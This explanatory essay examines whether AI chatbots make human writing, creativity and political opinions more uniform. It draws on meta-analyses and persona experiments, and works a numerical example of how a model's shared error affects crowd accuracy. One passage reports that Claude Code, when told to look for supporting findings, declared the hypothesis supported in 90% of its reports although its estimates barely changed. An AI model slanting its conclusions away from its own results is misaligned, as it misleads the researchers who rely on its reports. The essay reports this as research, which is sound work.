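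Mihm's idea that chatbots drift toward whatever is most likely in their training data does not seem to fully explain these results. The answer the models gave most often was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 cases. In open models with published intermediate stages, the largest step toward the shared answers came when developers trained them on examples of good replies. So the agreement seems to come in large part from similar training methods, which developers can change.

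Models that agree about trees can still disagree about politics. Parikh's census included GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the two models that picked opposite parties in nearly every race when Convovo asked them whom to vote for.

Longer answers are harder to compare. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a widely discussed claim that models' open-ended answers are nearly interchangeable. The original study counted two texts as alike if they scored above 0.8 on a numerical measure of similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, simply because both texts answered the same prompt. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain some of the similarity. The original study had no human answers for comparison, but Emily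 Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to both 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's, as reported in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026).

### Writing and ideas

People who use these models produce more similar work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarizes the best-known example, an experiment by Doshi and Hauser. Readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative than unassisted ones, but the AI-assisted stories resembled one another more.

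de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and 61 effects that compared people working with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average increase in similarity at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted work is more typical of its group than a random unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), had estimated 0.863, but from only six results in four studies.

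The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they listed unusual uses for a paperclip. The public transport task is closer to politics. There were also signs that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI, though Dolan notes that this finding comes from a small group of studies.

How much diversity is lost depends largely on who supplies the ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with AI help, and diversity fell mainly when the AI came up with the ideas. Nguyen and colleagues collected hypotheses and very short stories, and found the steepest loss when they simulated people copying the AI's text unchanged. Less diversity was lost when people contributed more at each step, or when the AI's answers came from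 a mixture of models and personas.

Varied personas may even remove the effect. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment but used ideas from versions of the AI given different instructions, and the stories became no more alike. The sample was only 97 stories, but the margin of error excludes an effect as large as the original.

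AI can also narrow what people do. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. Their play improved, but they converged on similar openings.

None of this shows that beliefs have converged. A chess player who adopts a stronger opening, or a writer who accepts a good plot, isn't giving up a conviction. As with the WildChat messages, texts can look alike even when their writers disagree, so a study of belief has to ask people what they believe. Someone who copies an AI's text adopts all of its wording but may not believe any of it, whereas political opinions in the experiments moved only a fraction of the way toward the model's views or not at all.

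In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots with a single voice make people's beliefs, as well as their writing, less varied. They propose interfaces that show several personas side by side, and call for studies of how users respond. The effect on opinions would depend on how people combined the personas' answers. If everyone saw answers at 3 and 7 on an opinion scale and moved toward the average of the two, the interface would pull them all toward 5, just as a single model at 5 would. It would preserve more disagreement if different people found different personas convincing.

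### When a loss of diversity makes a crowd less accurate

If a question has a correct answer, a simple identity links diversity to accuracy:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance

The crowd's error is the distance between the average opinion and the truth. Its formula is the earlier one for distance from the midpoint, rearranged, with the truth replacing the midpoint.

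Suppose people estimate the percentage of a country's workers who were born abroad. The true figure is 6%, and their estimates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. They then talk to a chatbot with a slope of 0.8.

| | Average estimate | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.0 | 13.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| Model at 1 | 3.4 | 12.52 | 5.76 | 6.76 |
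| Model at 4 | 4.0 | 9.76 | 5.76 | 4.00 |
| Model at 7 | 4.6 | 7.72 | 5.76 | 1.96 |

The model at 1 is badly wrong, yet it makes individuals slightly more accurate on average because it pulls in the most extreme estimates. It also makes the crowd's average less accurate, but a study that scored only individual accuracy would report an improvement. In this example, any model between about 0.6 and 4 would have both effects, while the model at 7 improves both individual accuracy and the crowd's average.

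A crowd becomes less accurate when its average moves away from the truth, and a common source can cause this because its error reaches everyone. The identity doesn't mean that diversity is always good for a crowd, since the model at 4 removes as much variance as the others but leaves the crowd's error unchanged.

Using several models can reduce that risk if their errors are independent. Suppose that each model typically misses the truth by 2 points, in a random direction, and that the slope is 0.2. The crowd's expected squared error is 2.72 if everyone uses one model and 0.80 if people divide evenly among four. But if the four models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, dividing among them lowers the expected squared error only to 2.34. With a slope of 0.8, using four independent models instead of one would lower it by only about 4%.

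A crowd also needs some members who are close to the truth and can persuade the others. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 21% of people start within one point of the correct answer. After a conversation with the model at 1, that share falls to 19% with a slope of 0.8 and to practically zero with a slope of 0.2, which leaves almost nobody to notice the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly warn that decision-makers overlook valuable options when they rely on highly correlated evaluations.

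### Facts and values

Whether individual or shared errors matter more depends on who makes the decision. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child acts on one opinion, so an error in that opinion matters even if other parents err in the opposite direction. Where the evidence is strong, this favours convergence. Costello and colleagues measured a fall in conspiracy beliefs, for example, and few people would regret that loss of diversity. In an election, individual errors can cancel out, so a shared error is more dangerous.

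*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues for preserving what is rare because unusual cases carry information that typical ones lack, rare events often have the largest consequences, and minorities who are already scarce in training data may disappear from what models write. These are good reasons for models to be able to produce unusual answers, but weaker reasons for wanting many people to hold unusual beliefs. Most rare beliefs about vaccines, for example, are rare because the evidence is against them. Science needs some people to test the consensus, but that doesn't require a third of the public to reject it.

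It is often unclear, though, whether the evidence has settled a question. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline a study in which 73 research teams analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A chatbot that confidently repeated any one team's result would remove a disagreement that the evidence supports.

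Alizadeh and colleagues then gave the task to two AI coding agents, 20 times each. Codex used as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex, so AI doesn't always narrow the range of approaches. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 90% of its reports, up from 10%, although the estimates barely changed. Someone who read only the conclusions would not have benefited from the variety of methods.

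The question of how much immigration a country should allow has no correct answer of this kind, so convergence can't make the public more accurate. But it can make people's opinions a poorer guide to their own interests. Suppose a farmer who employs migrant workers is best served by restrictions at 2, and a builder who competes with them for jobs is best served by restrictions at 8. If each starts with the opinion that suits them and a model at 5 moves both 20% of the way toward its own position, they end at 2.6 and 7.4. The average is still 5, but each now supports a policy further from the one that serves them best, and a vote would reveal less about what people want.

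The example overstates the value of disagreement because it assumes that people know their interests. Many political opinions come from party loyalty or bad information, and a society in which everyone moves slightly toward a compromise may be easier to govern. The stronger argument for protecting minority views is that nobody knows which ones will later seem right, as the case of Howard K. Smith and the Freedom Riders showed. But this requires only that such views stay in circulation, so it is mainly an argument against losing coverage, the range of positions that somebody still holds. The standard deviation of opinions could fall by a fifth without any position disappearing.

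Most political issues involve questions of both fact and value. People's views on immigration depend partly on its effect on wages, which researchers can study, and partly on how much they care about wages compared with other things. A study can therefore ask people about both before and after they talk to a chatbot. If they revise their estimate of the effect on wages and their policy preference changes accordingly, they may have learned something. If their preference moves toward the model's position while their factual beliefs stay the same, learning those facts can't explain the change.
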